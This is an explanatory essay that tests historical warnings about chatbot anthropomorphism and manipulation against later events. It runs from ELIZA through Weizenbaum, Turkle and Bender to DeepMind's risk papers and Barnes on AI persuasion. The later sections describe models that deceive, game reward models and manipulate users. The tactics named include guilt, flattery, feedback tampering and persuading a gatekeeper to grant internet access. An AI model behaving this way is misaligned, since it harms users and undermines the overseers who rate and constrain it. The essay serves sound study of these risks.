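# Warnings about anthropomorphism and emotional manipulation by chatbots, tested against the harms observed since

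## Chatbots taken for minds, and how a warning can be scored

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. ELIZA, the best known early chatbot, ran at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s and replied to users through a typewriter. Hundreds of millions of people now use its successors, including ChatGPT. From the beginning, some users have treated chatbots as if they had minds, and critics have warned about the possible consequences.

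The critics fall into two groups. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and later critics issued what can be called ethics warnings, about how people misread human-like text and about the companies that deploy the systems producing it. Safety warnings come from researchers on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and on existential risk. Mostly since about 2020, they have warned about what models may learn to do to people, including persuading and manipulating them.

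Four episodes since then test the warnings. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded from his conversations with the company's language model LaMDA that it was sentient. In February 2023 the new chat mode of Microsoft's search engine Bing, known internally as Sydney, produced threats against some of its users. Users of Replika, an app sold as a friend or partner, came to depend on it, and many grieved when its maker altered it. Since 2023 families, lawyers and doctors have linked chatbots to deaths and mental-health crises.

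### From ELIZA's rules to language models

Weizenbaum (1966) described ELIZA's whole procedure in order to dispel its mystique, writing that once such a program is explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". ELIZA scans the typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords, the largest of which, among those Weizenbaum had tried, held about fifty. The highest-ranking keyword in the sentence determines which rules the program applies. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I" because people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so the program can ask who that is. A decomposition rule then splits the sentence into parts around the keyword, and a reassembly rule puts some of those parts into a stock phrase, with changes such as "my" to "your". The program can turn any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into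 "How long have you been BLAH", regardless of what BLAH means.

In an invented exchange, someone types "I am worried about the exams", and ELIZA prints HOW LONG HAVE YOU BEEN WORRIED ABOUT THE EXAMS. The person continues, "My sister never calls." If the script tags "sister" as a family word, the reply may be TELL ME MORE ABOUT YOUR FAMILY. The word "my" also triggers a small memory mechanism, which stores a second reply, EARLIER YOU SAID YOUR SISTER NEVER CALLS, for later use. The person then types "The bus was late today", which contains no keyword. ELIZA may fall back on a remark such as PLEASE GO ON, but it may also print the stored reply, which gives the person good reason to feel that an attentive listener has noticed a sore point and come back to it.

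Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychotherapist so that the program would need no knowledge of the world. When a therapist hears about a long boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the therapist is ignorant of boats. Users largely made sense of the conversation themselves, by crediting the program with background knowledge, insight and reasoning. Weizenbaum reported that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

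A language model has no script of this kind and instead learns to produce text from large amounts of it. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. To answer a user, the model computes which fragments are likely to come next in the conversation, picks one, adds it, and repeats. Companies train the model further on sample dialogues and on people's ratings of its replies, which gives a chatbot its helpful and often warm manner. This further training can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when they are wrong or at risk.

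Language models differ from ELIZA in ways that matter here. ELIZA discarded nearly everything a user typed, whereas a language model works from the whole conversation, up to some limit, and several products keep notes between sessions. A language model can also produce a diagnosis, a plan or a declaration of love that nobody wrote for it, while ELIZA could only return the user's own words or its author's stock phrases. Weizenbaum's remedy no longer works well. A reader of ELIZA's script could say "I could have written that", but nobody can read a large model's weights that way, and whether such a model understands anything is disputed.

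### Attribution, harm and manipulation as separate claims

In psychology, anthropomorphism means attributing human-like properties to things that are not human. The form at issue here is mind attribution, or treating a program as if it understood, felt or intended something. When the program is a simple conversational one, this is usually called the ELIZA effect, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines as users reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. *LLMorphism* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. For most of history, only human beings produced open-ended, meaningful language that fitted its context, so a listener who inferred a mind from fluent and responsive talk was nearly always right. ELIZA prompted that inference with a few dozen keywords, and language models provide far more of the cues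 that prompt it.

Writers on the subject often treat three claims as one: that people will attribute minds to chatbots, that doing so will harm them, and that chatbots will manipulate them. A reader can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Evidence that people attribute minds to chatbots has to come from what users say about a chatbot, how they behave towards it, and how they answer when a researcher asks whether it has feelings. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* (2026) distinguishes attribution from the cues that may prompt it, such as a name, an avatar, an emoji, a "typing" indicator or simulated empathy. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) likewise separates human perception from the system's human-like behaviour. A chatbot's own statement that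 it is lonely is one of these cues, and it bears on mind attribution only once somebody responds to the chatbot as if it were lonely. Even that response is ambiguous, since a person may thank a chatbot or apologise to it without believing that it has feelings. Chat logs record this behaviour, but someone has to ask users what they believe.

Harm is harder to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The products differ here too. People buy or use a companion chatbot, such as Replika or Character.AI, mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is an assistant for many tasks, though some people also use it as a confidant. With both kinds, critics most often have in mind emotional dependence, meaning reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that persists although it harms the user or displaces other parts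 of life. If a survey finds that heavy users of companion chatbots are lonelier than other people, the survey alone cannot show whether the chatbots made them lonely or lonely people sought out the chatbots. An experiment that randomly assigns people to more or less use can, at least over the weeks that it lasts. A court file can show in detail how one person's life went, but not how many others used the same product without injury. The words "doing so" also require the harm to result from attributing a mind to the chatbot. This excludes real harm from dangerous advice given to somebody who regards the chatbot as a search engine.

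To say that a chatbot manipulates people is to make a claim about the system and whoever built it. Emotional manipulation means influence that works through guilt, fear, attachment or similar pressure instead of reasons. A transcript can establish that a chatbot produced a threat or plea of this kind, but establishing that it moved the reader requires knowing what the reader did afterwards and, ideally, what a similar reader did without it. Nor can a transcript settle where the pressure came from, since several causes would produce much the same text. A company may have designed the product to keep people talking, training on users' ratings may have unintentionally favoured clinging replies, or the model may be pursuing a goal that the user's compliance would serve. These causes matter differently to the two groups, because the ethics critics wrote chiefly about companies and the safety researchers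 about what models learn.

ELIZA is good evidence about whether people attribute minds to chatbots, but not about the separate claim that chatbots manipulate people. People attributed understanding to it even though no training had shaped it and no firm earned anything from their attention.

### Grading a dated warning

A warning counts only if it is a passage in a paper, book, talk or post that readers can find and that demonstrably predates the events it is supposed to have foreseen. An author's later recollection of having been worried does not qualify. Each passage gets two grades, one for correctness and one for difficulty. Correctness is 0 if the claim was unambiguously wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was unambiguously right. Difficulty measures how hard the claim was to foresee at the time of writing, with 1 for something already generally known, 2 for an expert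 consensus, 3 for speculation in line with the trend, 4 for a claim that went beyond the trend or was unusually detailed, and 5 for a prescient claim with no trend to go on.

The scheme comes from Arb Research, a consultancy that applied it to the predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had asked for the study to find out whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future. The results show that a hit rate alone is not enough, because it ignores how difficult the predictions were. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* counts the predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and turned out clearly right or wrong. Asimov was right in 23 of 52 (44 per cent) and Heinlein in 19 of 60 (32 per cent), a modest gap.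 Among the difficult predictions (grades 4 and 5), Asimov was right in 10 of 21 but Heinlein in only 1 of 17, so Heinlein's successes were mostly on easy predictions.

Arb also multiplied the two grades to get a single figure, which it called "smartness". A fully correct claim that was common knowledge when its author made it scores 2 x 1 = 2, and a fully correct statement of expert consensus scores 2 x 2 = 4. A near miss on something that nobody else foresaw scores 1 x 5 = 5, which is higher than both.

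Multiplying the grades makes some sense, since stating the obvious correctly takes no foresight. But it gives odd results, and they are odder for warnings than for predictions about space travel. The middle grade for correctness covers both near misses and statements too ambiguous to judge, so an author can get 5 points for being original and unclear. A wrong claim scores 0 however original it is, so it loses no points. Someone who makes five wild forecasts and gets one completely right and four wrong averages 10 / 5 = 2, the same as someone who is always right about things everyone knows. Warnings also have a practical purpose. If experts agree that a product is dangerous and the public does not know it, the person who repeats the consensus loudly may do more good than the one with a novel idea, but will score less. Reporting the two grades separately is more informative than multiplying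 them.

The difficulty of a warning also falls as time passes. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper had already reported that people took his program for a human being, so anyone who later gave the general ethics warning that people would see minds in chatbots was repeating a published observation. A later author can earn a high grade for difficulty only by adding something, such as which people would be most affected or what a company would do with their attachment.

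The Brier score is a more exact measure than such grades. It averages the squared gap between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so it needs stated probabilities, which warnings almost never include. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, calls it inappropriate for texts like these and defends subjective grading as still informative. When he had a language model extract and grade the predictions in one of Asimov's articles, ten matched predictions in Arb's set, and the model gave seven of those ten the same grade for correctness. He did not attempt to grade difficulty, which he expected to be trickier. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) applies the rubric, including difficulty, to a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. A person's grades and a model's differed on average by 0.83 points for difficulty and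 0.75 for correctness, and the correctness gap is large because that scale only goes up to 2. Limitations of the models at the time may explain part of these gaps, but a one-point difference between two warnings should not carry much weight.

Even a good total score has to be compared with something, and Karnofsky concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good record. He instead reads the predictions and judges how hard they were to get right. The same applies to warnings about chatbots, so the wording of each warning matters at least as much as its score.

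### Traps in scoring warnings

Vague wording is the most common problem. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a 1983 forecast that "large" corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a "significant number" of farms by 2000. Since the forecaster defined neither term, nobody can now say whether he was right. Weizenbaum's first warning has a similar weakness. He wrote that "a certain danger lurks there", referring to the ease with which ELIZA kept up an illusion of understanding, and on its own the sentence would fit almost any later misfortune with a chatbot. The lines around it are narrower. They concern people who must decide how far to trust what a computer prints, and who may credit it with judgment because it seems to understand. They do not cover loneliness, love or despair. A grader who reads the sentence alone will be too generous, but insisting on the narrowest reading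 can be too harsh. Arb's scorers marked Heinlein wrong for writing in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years on, apparently because they took him to mean travel for the masses, even though Sputnik flew eight years later.

Many warnings also lack a deadline. Arb had the same problem and generally used the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. For chatbots, it is simpler and sufficient to grade each warning as things stand in October 2026 and to separate "has not happened yet" from "was wrong".

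Selection can also make a poor record look good. A forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 per cent of them right still has 20 successes to list, and the list will look remarkable to anyone who never sees the other 480. The same thing can happen to a whole field without any dishonesty, because people quote the passages that later events made interesting. Karnofsky guarded against this by picking writers who were famous for their fiction, not for having been right about the future. Arb then left out the fiction and searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of the whole. The equivalent for warnings about chatbots is to assess a whole text, including the fears that did not come true.

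People issue warnings to prevent what they describe, which complicates scoring in a way that rarely affects predictions about technology. If a company reads that its product may make teenagers dependent and changes the product, the harm may never appear, and a naive grader will mark the warning wrong even though it was useful. Such a warning is better read as a conditional: if firms sell this product without that safeguard, this harm will follow. Where firms added the safeguard, the condition was not met and the warning gets no grade. Because anyone whose warning failed could claim to have prevented the harm, this exemption should apply only where there is evidence that somebody changed course, and preferably evidence that the warning was the reason.

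Authors also claim credit after the event, and readers give it to them. After a bad outcome, someone finds an old text that mentions chatbots and harm, and the resemblance passes for foresight. The test is whether the text had the mechanism right. Suppose an author predicted that advanced models would manipulate people to pursue the models' own goals, and then a company released an app designed to prolong conversations. Users felt pressure in both cases, but the prediction was about the model's goals, and the app is not evidence for that part. Hindsight also distorts the grade for difficulty, because it is hard to remember that a known outcome was ever uncertain. The best available correction is to check how many other people publishing in the same year as the text had already made the same claim.

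## What the ethics critics warned of, from Weizenbaum to 2021

The focus of the ethics warnings shifted between 1966 and 2021. Weizenbaum wrote about one person alone with a program. By early 2021, the best-known critics were writing about how machine-generated text affects whole groups of people. A long catalogue of risks published that December again covered the lone user, now one looking for a therapist or a friend. The three texts therefore apply to different later events.

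### Weizenbaum's secretary

The 1966 paper on ELIZA has one sentence about danger, but the rest is calmer in tone than the paper's reputation suggests. Weizenbaum thought it psychologically useful that users read a purpose into ELIZA's questions, because this preserved their "sense of being heard and understood". He added that this sense may also be illusory between two people.

Weizenbaum published his most famous piece of evidence in a 1967 article. He wrote that his secretary had asked for some time with ELIZA and, after a few moments, had asked him to leave the room. He presented this as a sign of the program's success in maintaining the illusion of understanding. *Does It Hold Up?*, in The New Republic, points out that she had seen him create the program. He retold the incident for the rest of his life.

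Other people also retold the story, and it changed. Jerz, in *Interactive Fiction*, quotes a version by Richard Wallace, who wrote the later chatbot A.L.I.C.E. In Wallace's version, secretaries and office staff take ELIZA for a real therapist and spend hours telling it their problems, and the secretary is outraged when she learns that Weizenbaum can read the logs. In both versions, a woman typed something private into a computer and did not want her employer to see it. Someone writing a diary would want the same privacy. Apparently nobody asked her what she thought the program was, and neither version records it.

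In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum drew a much stronger conclusion. He wrote that very short contact with a fairly simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*). He said that he had not realised this before and that it led him to think about the relationship between individuals and computers.

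Read loosely, "delusional" is a harsh word for mind attribution, and describes people who for a while treat a program as a listener that understands them. If it refers to delusion in the psychiatric sense, a false belief held firmly against the evidence, the sentence predicts mental illness in healthy people after a few minutes at a typewriter. Weizenbaum's evidence supports the loose reading at most. He offered anecdotes, with no count of how many people used ELIZA or how many it fooled, no comparison with users of another program, and no follow-up to see whether the impression lasted until the next day. He described no lasting harm to anyone. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised the separate, clinical claim about modern chatbots in 2023.

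The University of St Andrews' lecture notes on the book, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, list three reactions that shocked him: people wanted private conversations with ELIZA, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed the program had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. The therapists' reaction is better evidence than the secretary's because their profession gave them reason to know what listening involves. If their reaction was typical, expertise protects people from the ELIZA effect less than one would hope, and that can be checked against later cases.

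Weizenbaum's larger fear concerned judgment. According to The New Republic, he feared that people who attribute feelings, thoughts and identities to computers would form harmful attachments to them and put the computers' decisions above human intuition and needs. *The Limits of Computation*, a rereading of his book in the light of ChatGPT, quotes him as writing that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" pressures already at work. Weizenbaum's book also contains forecasts unrelated to chatbots, including that speech recognition would make conversations much easier to monitor. John McCarthy, a founder of the field of artificial intelligence, dismissed as baseless the suggestion that the Pentagon would use speech research for this purpose, but Smithsonian magazine notes that such uses stopped being theoretical long ago.

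Much of the rest is a moral claim rather than a forecast. Weizenbaum held that there are tasks "which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not computers can do them, and that these included tasks requiring wisdom as long as nobody knew how to make a computer wise. No event could show this to be right or wrong, because someone could agree with Weizenbaum about every fact and still reject it.

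### Therapy, pleasure and play

The task Weizenbaum had most in mind was psychotherapy. He joked in 1984 that with ten more minutes' thought he might have made ELIZA a bartender instead of a therapist. Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist and once his friend and collaborator, took computer therapy seriously and expected it to work well precisely because patients would find it hard to distinguish from human therapy. In 1975 the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of terminals like large telephone booths, where anyone could talk to an attentive and mostly nondirective psychotherapist for a few dollars a session. Weizenbaum said he detested the idea, and later called it obscene.

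Colby and Weizenbaum both expected patients to respond to a program as they would to a therapist, but Weizenbaum wanted the treatment forbidden for this reason, which Colby considered its strength. McCarthy made the bluntest case against Weizenbaum, writing that using programs as psychotherapists "would be moral if it would cure people". On that view, a trial with patients would settle the matter. Weizenbaum could not have accepted a trial as decisive, because he thought a machine was no substitute for human empathy even if the patient noticed no difference.

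A feminist version of the objection starts from the secretary. Everything known about her comes from Weizenbaum, who employed her and treated her wish for privacy as a symptom. She may have enjoyed the exchange, tried saying something she found hard to say to anybody, or been glad of a listener that, unlike her employer, had no power over her. In Weizenbaum's later account, people either see through the program or are deluded by it, which leaves no room for pleasure, play or healing. Yet nobody calls it delusion when adults weep over characters in novels or talk to their dogs, or when children scold their dolls. His own 1966 remark about the usefulness of feeling heard also counts against this account.

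The objection is correct on one point: that a person confided in a program does not show that she was deceived, let alone harmed, and Weizenbaum drew both conclusions too quickly. His defenders can still make two replies. First, people who play at something can usually stop, and a novel does not reply, remember the reader's troubles or gain anything when the reader comes back. ELIZA gained nothing either, so the comparison with novels and dolls fits it better than it fits a product whose maker earns money from long conversations. Second, Sagan's booths were attractive partly because they were cheap, and an institution that installs them to save money may take the human therapist away from patients who never asked for a replacement. Whether people heal is a question of fact, and in 1976 neither side had results from patients.

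### Robot pets and companions

For the next few decades, critics of attachment to machines wrote about toys and robots more often than chatbots. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) that an elderly person could benefit substantially from a robot pet only by being mistaken about what the pet was. This sharpens Weizenbaum's complaint by making the comfort depend on a false belief, but it also makes the complaint easier to attack. Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber had already reported, in *Computers Are Social Actors* (1994), experiments in which experienced computer users followed social rules such as politeness towards a computer, although they did not believe it was human. People may therefore also be able to take comfort in a machine without being mistaken about what it is.

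Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the most testable of these intermediate warnings. In *Alone Together* (2011), she drew on years of observing and interviewing children and old people with robotic toys and pets. She found people willing to consider robots as friends, confidants and even romantic partners, a readiness she called the "robotic moment". She worried that a companion that makes no demands would come to seem good enough, and that people would then expect less of one another. This claim about displacement, or what happens to the rest of a person's life, was more definite than anything Weizenbaum had offered. Turkle also had far more material than he did, but her observations and interviews included no comparison group that could show whether the machines had changed anybody's other relationships.

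### The reader supplies the meaning

In March 2021, about twenty months before the release of ChatGPT, Bender, Gebru and colleagues presented *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked whether language models were getting too big. Much of the paper concerns the energy used in training and the web text the models are trained on, but its account of how people read the models' output has lasted best.

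Bender and colleagues begin with the training text, which they argue contains only form, meaning the words and their order, and not what the writers meant. Older models predicted each word from roughly the five words before it and soon drifted off topic. Models built on the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, take in much longer stretches and can stay on one topic for paragraphs. As an example, Bender and colleagues print GPT-3's answer to a question about the leader of the Russian mercenary company Wagner. The answer is a full, encyclopaedia-style biography with dates, commands and campaigns.

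People understand one another by working out what the other person believes and intends. Speakers and listeners rely on shared knowledge, keep track of what the other knows, and leave much unsaid. Readers also infer the beliefs and intentions of writers they have never met. Someone who opens an anonymous letter immediately starts to picture its author and uses that picture to interpret the words.

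People readily find meaning and intent in text from a language model, a tendency for which Bender and colleagues cite Weizenbaum's 1976 book and the experiments of Nass and his co-authors. They argue that the model has no intention to communicate and no representation of the reader's state of mind, since nothing in its training involved sharing thoughts with a listener. If someone types that the day has been dreadful and a program replies that it is glad they mentioned it, the reader feels that somebody is glad. On this account nobody is, and the sense of being understood comes wholly from the reader's own skill with language. Bender and colleagues therefore call such a system a "stochastic parrot", because it strings together word sequences according to their probabilities without any reference to meaning.

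Bender and colleagues argue that this misreading can cause harm because people assume some person or organisation is accountable for what a sentence says, but synthetic text can enter a conversation with nobody accountable for it. In a footnote, they deny that steering a model towards a certain style or topic gives it an intention to communicate. Their test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of its output.

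The argument combines a claim about readers with a claim about models, and the claim about models is weaker. Although the training data held no listener, a model might still form some internal picture of one, because a system that has to predict the next line of a letter may do better if it keeps track of whom the letter addresses. The paper also defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings, which leaves out the further training on people's ratings that chatbots now receive. But the warning about users depends only on the claim about readers, because people can read too much into a system whether it understands a little or nothing.

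The harms in the paper are specific, and several had already happened or had at least been demonstrated:

- Stereotyping. Web text over-represents the views of privileged groups, and models reproduce its associations and may amplify them. Readers who belong to a stereotyped group suffer psychological harm, and other readers may discriminate more.
- Denigration. Models can produce openly abusive language, with similar but sharper effects.
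- Extremist ideology. In a 2020 study Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse showed that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Recruiters could fill message boards with such posts, so that a newcomer feels surrounded by people who think alike.
- Wrongful arrest. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software had turned his "good morning" in Arabic into "attack them" in Hebrew. Fluent translation hides the errors that a clumsy one would give away.

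In the last case a human author did mean something, and the software failed to convey it. The paper also discusses models that leak personal details from their training data, a risk it explicitly separates from any illusion of meaning.

None of these harms falls on a person who talks to a chatbot for company. Bender and colleagues do not discuss users who become emotionally dependent on a system, harm themselves, or decide that a model is sentient. The psychological harm they describe is to people who encounter insults or stereotypes about their own group. They knew of at least the technical literature on companion chatbots, since they cite a 2020 paper on XiaoIce, which its makers described in the title as an empathetic social chatbot. They cite it only in the footnote about steering a model's style.

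Two passages come nearer. The introduction warns that people's tendency to find meaning where there is none can mislead "both NLP researchers and the general public" (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language). Naming researchers was unflattering to the paper's own audience and more specific than a general remark about gullible users. But believing a text is meaningful is different from believing its source is conscious, and that difference matters for the 2022 article in which Timnit Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell claimed vindication.

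The other passage is in the conclusion, where Bender and colleagues write that applications that aim to "believably mimic humans" bring a risk of extreme harms, and that work on synthetic human behaviour is a "bright line" in ethical AI development. This warning identified the right kind of product to worry about. It would also cover nearly everything that later went wrong with chatbots, but largely because it is so broad. Bender and colleagues name no type of harm and no mechanism, and the potential victims they mention are society and different social groups, not individual users. In the same paragraph they call for research into the benefits, harms and risks of mimicking humans, so they evidently thought the details still had to be worked out.

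### The risks DeepMind expected

In December 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) set out 21 risks in six areas. Most of its 23 authors worked at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, so the warning came from inside the industry. Some also worked on AI safety, and the paper draws on both the ethics and safety literatures, but it excludes risks that depend on capabilities several years away. One area covers harms to people who converse with a system. Most chatbots and voice assistants did not run on language models at the time, but Weidinger and colleagues expected that to change and new products to follow, including advanced care robots, educational assistants and "companionship agents".

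"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" (2021) illustrates most of its risks with a short invented exchange. In the one for anthropomorphism, a user writes of feeling anxious and sad and of needing therapy or a friend. The system replies that it is a fully qualified practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy and asks when the user feels anxious. The credential is false, and the user is vulnerable and has a reason to believe it.

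People infer one human trait from another, so a system that sounds human seems likely to have empathy, see things from the user's side, reason sensibly and have a stable identity. Users then trust it more than it deserves. They may rely on it for psychotherapy, where mistakes do damage, be disappointed when it proves unfit for the purpose, or act on what it tells them without reflection. Weidinger and colleagues add that if the agent seems responsible for what it says, people may blame it and overlook the company that built it.

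These effects do not require the user to be fooled. Weidinger and colleagues cite 2012 work by Kim and Sundar on "mindless" anthropomorphism, in which people respond more socially to a more human-like chatbot even though they know it is not human. This repeats the finding of the 1994 experiments. If the effects do not depend on a false belief, correcting the belief cannot be relied on to remove them, so a notice that says "you are talking to an AI" gives little protection. Weidinger and colleagues do not fully follow this through, since they also repeat advice from Google's design researchers that products should make clear what they are, because people who confuse an AI with a human may disclose too much or rely on it too heavily. Such a notice might help those people, but it would not have helped Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew she was talking to a program.

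People may also confide in a chatbot because it is not human. Among its reasons why people tell chatbots private things, the paper includes a remark by Alison Darcy, the founder of the mental-health company Woebot, that removing the human being removes the stigma. The paper also describes an experiment in which people gave more private information to a human-like chatbot than to a machine-like one. This is evidence that people confide because a chatbot seems human, but Darcy's explanation is at least as plausible for subjects that people are ashamed of.

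A separate entry on nudging and manipulation is the closest that the 2021 ethics texts come to discussing emotional dependence. It warns that the private thoughts and emotions users reveal in conversation could help a company build "addictive applications". The entry also compares chatbots with recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or game to offer next. Earlier research had found that video recommendations induced excessive use. Weidinger and colleagues reason that if developers tuned a chatbot to the same measures of success, its users might spend time on it that they later regret, and their well-being might fall. This conditional warning is well formed, but it concerns overuse. The paper does not describe users who love a chatbot or grieve when it changes.

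The paper discusses self-harm twice, both times outside the pages on anthropomorphism. Under information hazards, it considers a person who asks about means of suicide and gets an accurate answer instead of a referral to a helpline. That answer, it says, could be implicated in the user's self-harm. Under misinformation, it describes a test in which medical practitioners, posing as a fictitious patient, asked a chatbot built on GPT-3 whether they should kill themselves, and it replied that it thought they should. In both cases the danger lies in what the system tells the user. The paper does not connect this danger with the user's attachment to the system, or consider that a suicidal user might also be a lonely one.

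The paper labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Observed risks are well documented and need a strategy to reduce them, while anticipated risks need further analysis to establish how likely they are and when they matter. The observed risks include stereotyping, toxic language, bad medical advice and the practice of giving assistants submissive female personas. Overreliance through anthropomorphism and the exploitation of users' trust are anticipated risks.

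The label helps with grading because it shows that the authors were making a forecast, not reporting a fact. It was also candid, since they said that research on how people deal with powerful language agents was sparse, and the studies they could cite mostly concerned weaker chatbots. But the label also affected priorities, and a laboratory that followed the paper would have worked on toxic language first and commissioned a study of lonely users. In 2021, nobody knew whether confiding in programs harmed people, or how often.

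### The claims to test

Leaving out the moral judgments, which no event can confirm, these texts yield nine claims.

1. Ordinary people will credit even a simple program with understanding after very short contact (Weizenbaum, 1976, with "delusional" in its loose sense).
2. Contact with such a program can produce delusions in the psychiatric sense in people with no prior illness (the same sentence, read strictly).
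3. People will form harmful attachments to computers and put the computers' judgment above human judgment (Weizenbaum, 1976).
4. People will accept machines as friends and partners, and will come to expect less of one another (Turkle, 2011).
5. Readers, researchers among them, will take fluent machine text for the words of someone who means them and answers for them (Bender and colleagues, March 2021).
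6. That misreading will contribute to stereotyping, denigration, extremist recruitment and wrongful arrest, and systems that believably mimic humans will risk extreme harms of a kind not specified (Bender and colleagues).
7. People will rely on human-like chatbots for therapy or friendship, and some will come to harm, even though they know that they are talking to a machine (Weidinger and colleagues, December 2021).
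8. Chatbots tuned to the same measures as recommender systems will induce excessive use and lower their users' well-being (Weidinger and colleagues).
9. Chatbots will contribute to self-harm by giving suicidal users bad advice, or accurate information where they needed help (Weidinger and colleagues).

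## What safety researchers warned of: persuasion and manipulation by AI

The ethics critics saw the danger mainly in how people read machine-generated text and in the companies that deploy it. Safety researchers added a third source, the training process. Training adjusts a model until it scores well on some measure, and if influencing people raises the score, the model can become good at it even though nobody wanted that. Three texts from 2021 explore the possible consequences. They are mostly concerned with what whole societies would come to believe, and much less with what would happen to a person who talked to a chatbot every evening.

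### Manipulation that nobody intended

The first text, *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), appeared in March 2021, the same month as the stochastic parrots paper. It deals with trained systems whose only action is to produce text for a person. All six authors worked at DeepMind, including Laura Weidinger, first author of the laboratory's December catalogue of risks. Earlier work on AI accidents had mostly imagined robots and other systems that act on the physical world, perhaps because a system that could only talk seemed unable to do much serious harm. Kenton and colleagues wanted to challenge that assumption.

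They trace the trouble to misspecification, a gap between what the designer wants and what the designer builds. The gap can come from the training data, as when a model learns from web text full of errors and prejudice. It can also come from the training procedure, or appear later when the system meets situations unlike any it trained on. The score used in training is a particular weak point, because nobody can write a formula for "a good conversation". Designers instead score something easier to measure, and heavy training tends to raise that score in ways that don't serve the original aim. In a 2020 experiment on summarising text, the score came from a second model trained to predict people's ratings. The summariser eventually earned high scores for summaries that people rated poorly. In a 2017 experiment, negotiating programs that practised against each other learned to deceive, although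 no human had designed them to.

Kenton and colleagues define deception and manipulation without reference to intention, because it is unclear whether current systems have intentions. Under their definition, a message is manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their rational deliberation, left them with a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured them by attaching a negative consequence to refusal. "Benefit" can simply mean a better score on whatever the training rewarded. A message is deceptive if the person takes it to mean something false and acts in a way that benefits the system and would be sensible if the false meaning were true. A false statement that does not benefit the system counts as an error. White lies and withheld information can count as deception.

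Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely all night. She feels guilty and stays for another half hour. If the company trained the model to prolong conversations, the reply meets the definition, because guilt kept her there and training rewarded replies that keep users talking. If the model was only trained to predict text, and produced the line because romantic fiction is full of such lines, the same reply is not manipulation, because training did not reward keeping her there. The reply also fails to meet the definition if she laughs and closes the app. Unlike the everyday sense of emotional manipulation, the definition therefore can't be applied without the transcript, her reason for staying and the company's training objective, which outsiders seldom know.

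In other respects the definition is very broad. It can cover graphic pictures of the effects of smoking, and even jokes and plot twists, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. They accept this because they would rather notice too much than too little.

They also list tactics that a language agent might use on someone whose wishes conflict with its objective. It might flatter the person, offer superficial sympathy, induce guilt, suggest that friends would disapprove, make the person doubt their own judgment, or threaten to stop talking to them. The examples follow a philosopher's survey of how people manipulate one another, so compiling them took no technical foresight. The original contribution was the claim that an ordinary training mistake could produce the same behaviour in a machine.

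Kenton and colleagues worried most about two forms of manipulation. One is feedback tampering, in which a system that learns from a person's ratings starts manipulating that person instead of improving its answers. They suggested that someone outside the conversation might do the rating, since a person the system has just charmed is poorly placed to notice it. The other is a system that persuades a human gatekeeper to give it more freedom, such as access to the internet, an idea for which they cited Eliezer Yudkowsky from 2002.

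Kenton and colleagues explicitly exclude both undue trust in systems that people could mistake for human beings and harm that arises because users misunderstand what a system tells them. They consider these problems important but separate from their subject, which is the designer's mistakes. The paper therefore does not cover the ELIZA effect, and an episode in which somebody takes a chatbot for a person does not test its warnings. Suicide does come up, through the same test of GPT-3 on a fictitious patient that the December catalogue described. Kenton and colleagues classify this example as harmful content, because it gives bad advice to a troubled user, and do not connect it with manipulation.

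### Time spent with companions and assistants

In *Risks from AI persuasion* (December 2021), the alignment researcher Beth Barnes asked whether persuasive AI might be dangerous in its own right, before any system could pursue long-term plans. She drew heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman. She thought the threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, but large enough to be worth working on.

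Much of her evidence suggests that persuasion is hard. Political canvassing in the United States seems to have very small effects. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The studies of propaganda she found mostly showed shifts of one or two percentage points in vote share, though from exposure of only minutes a week. She also argues from evolution that people whom any stranger could easily persuade would have fared badly, so there are probably few easy tricks left to discover. All this is evidence against the popular fear that a machine could change people's minds with one perfectly chosen message.

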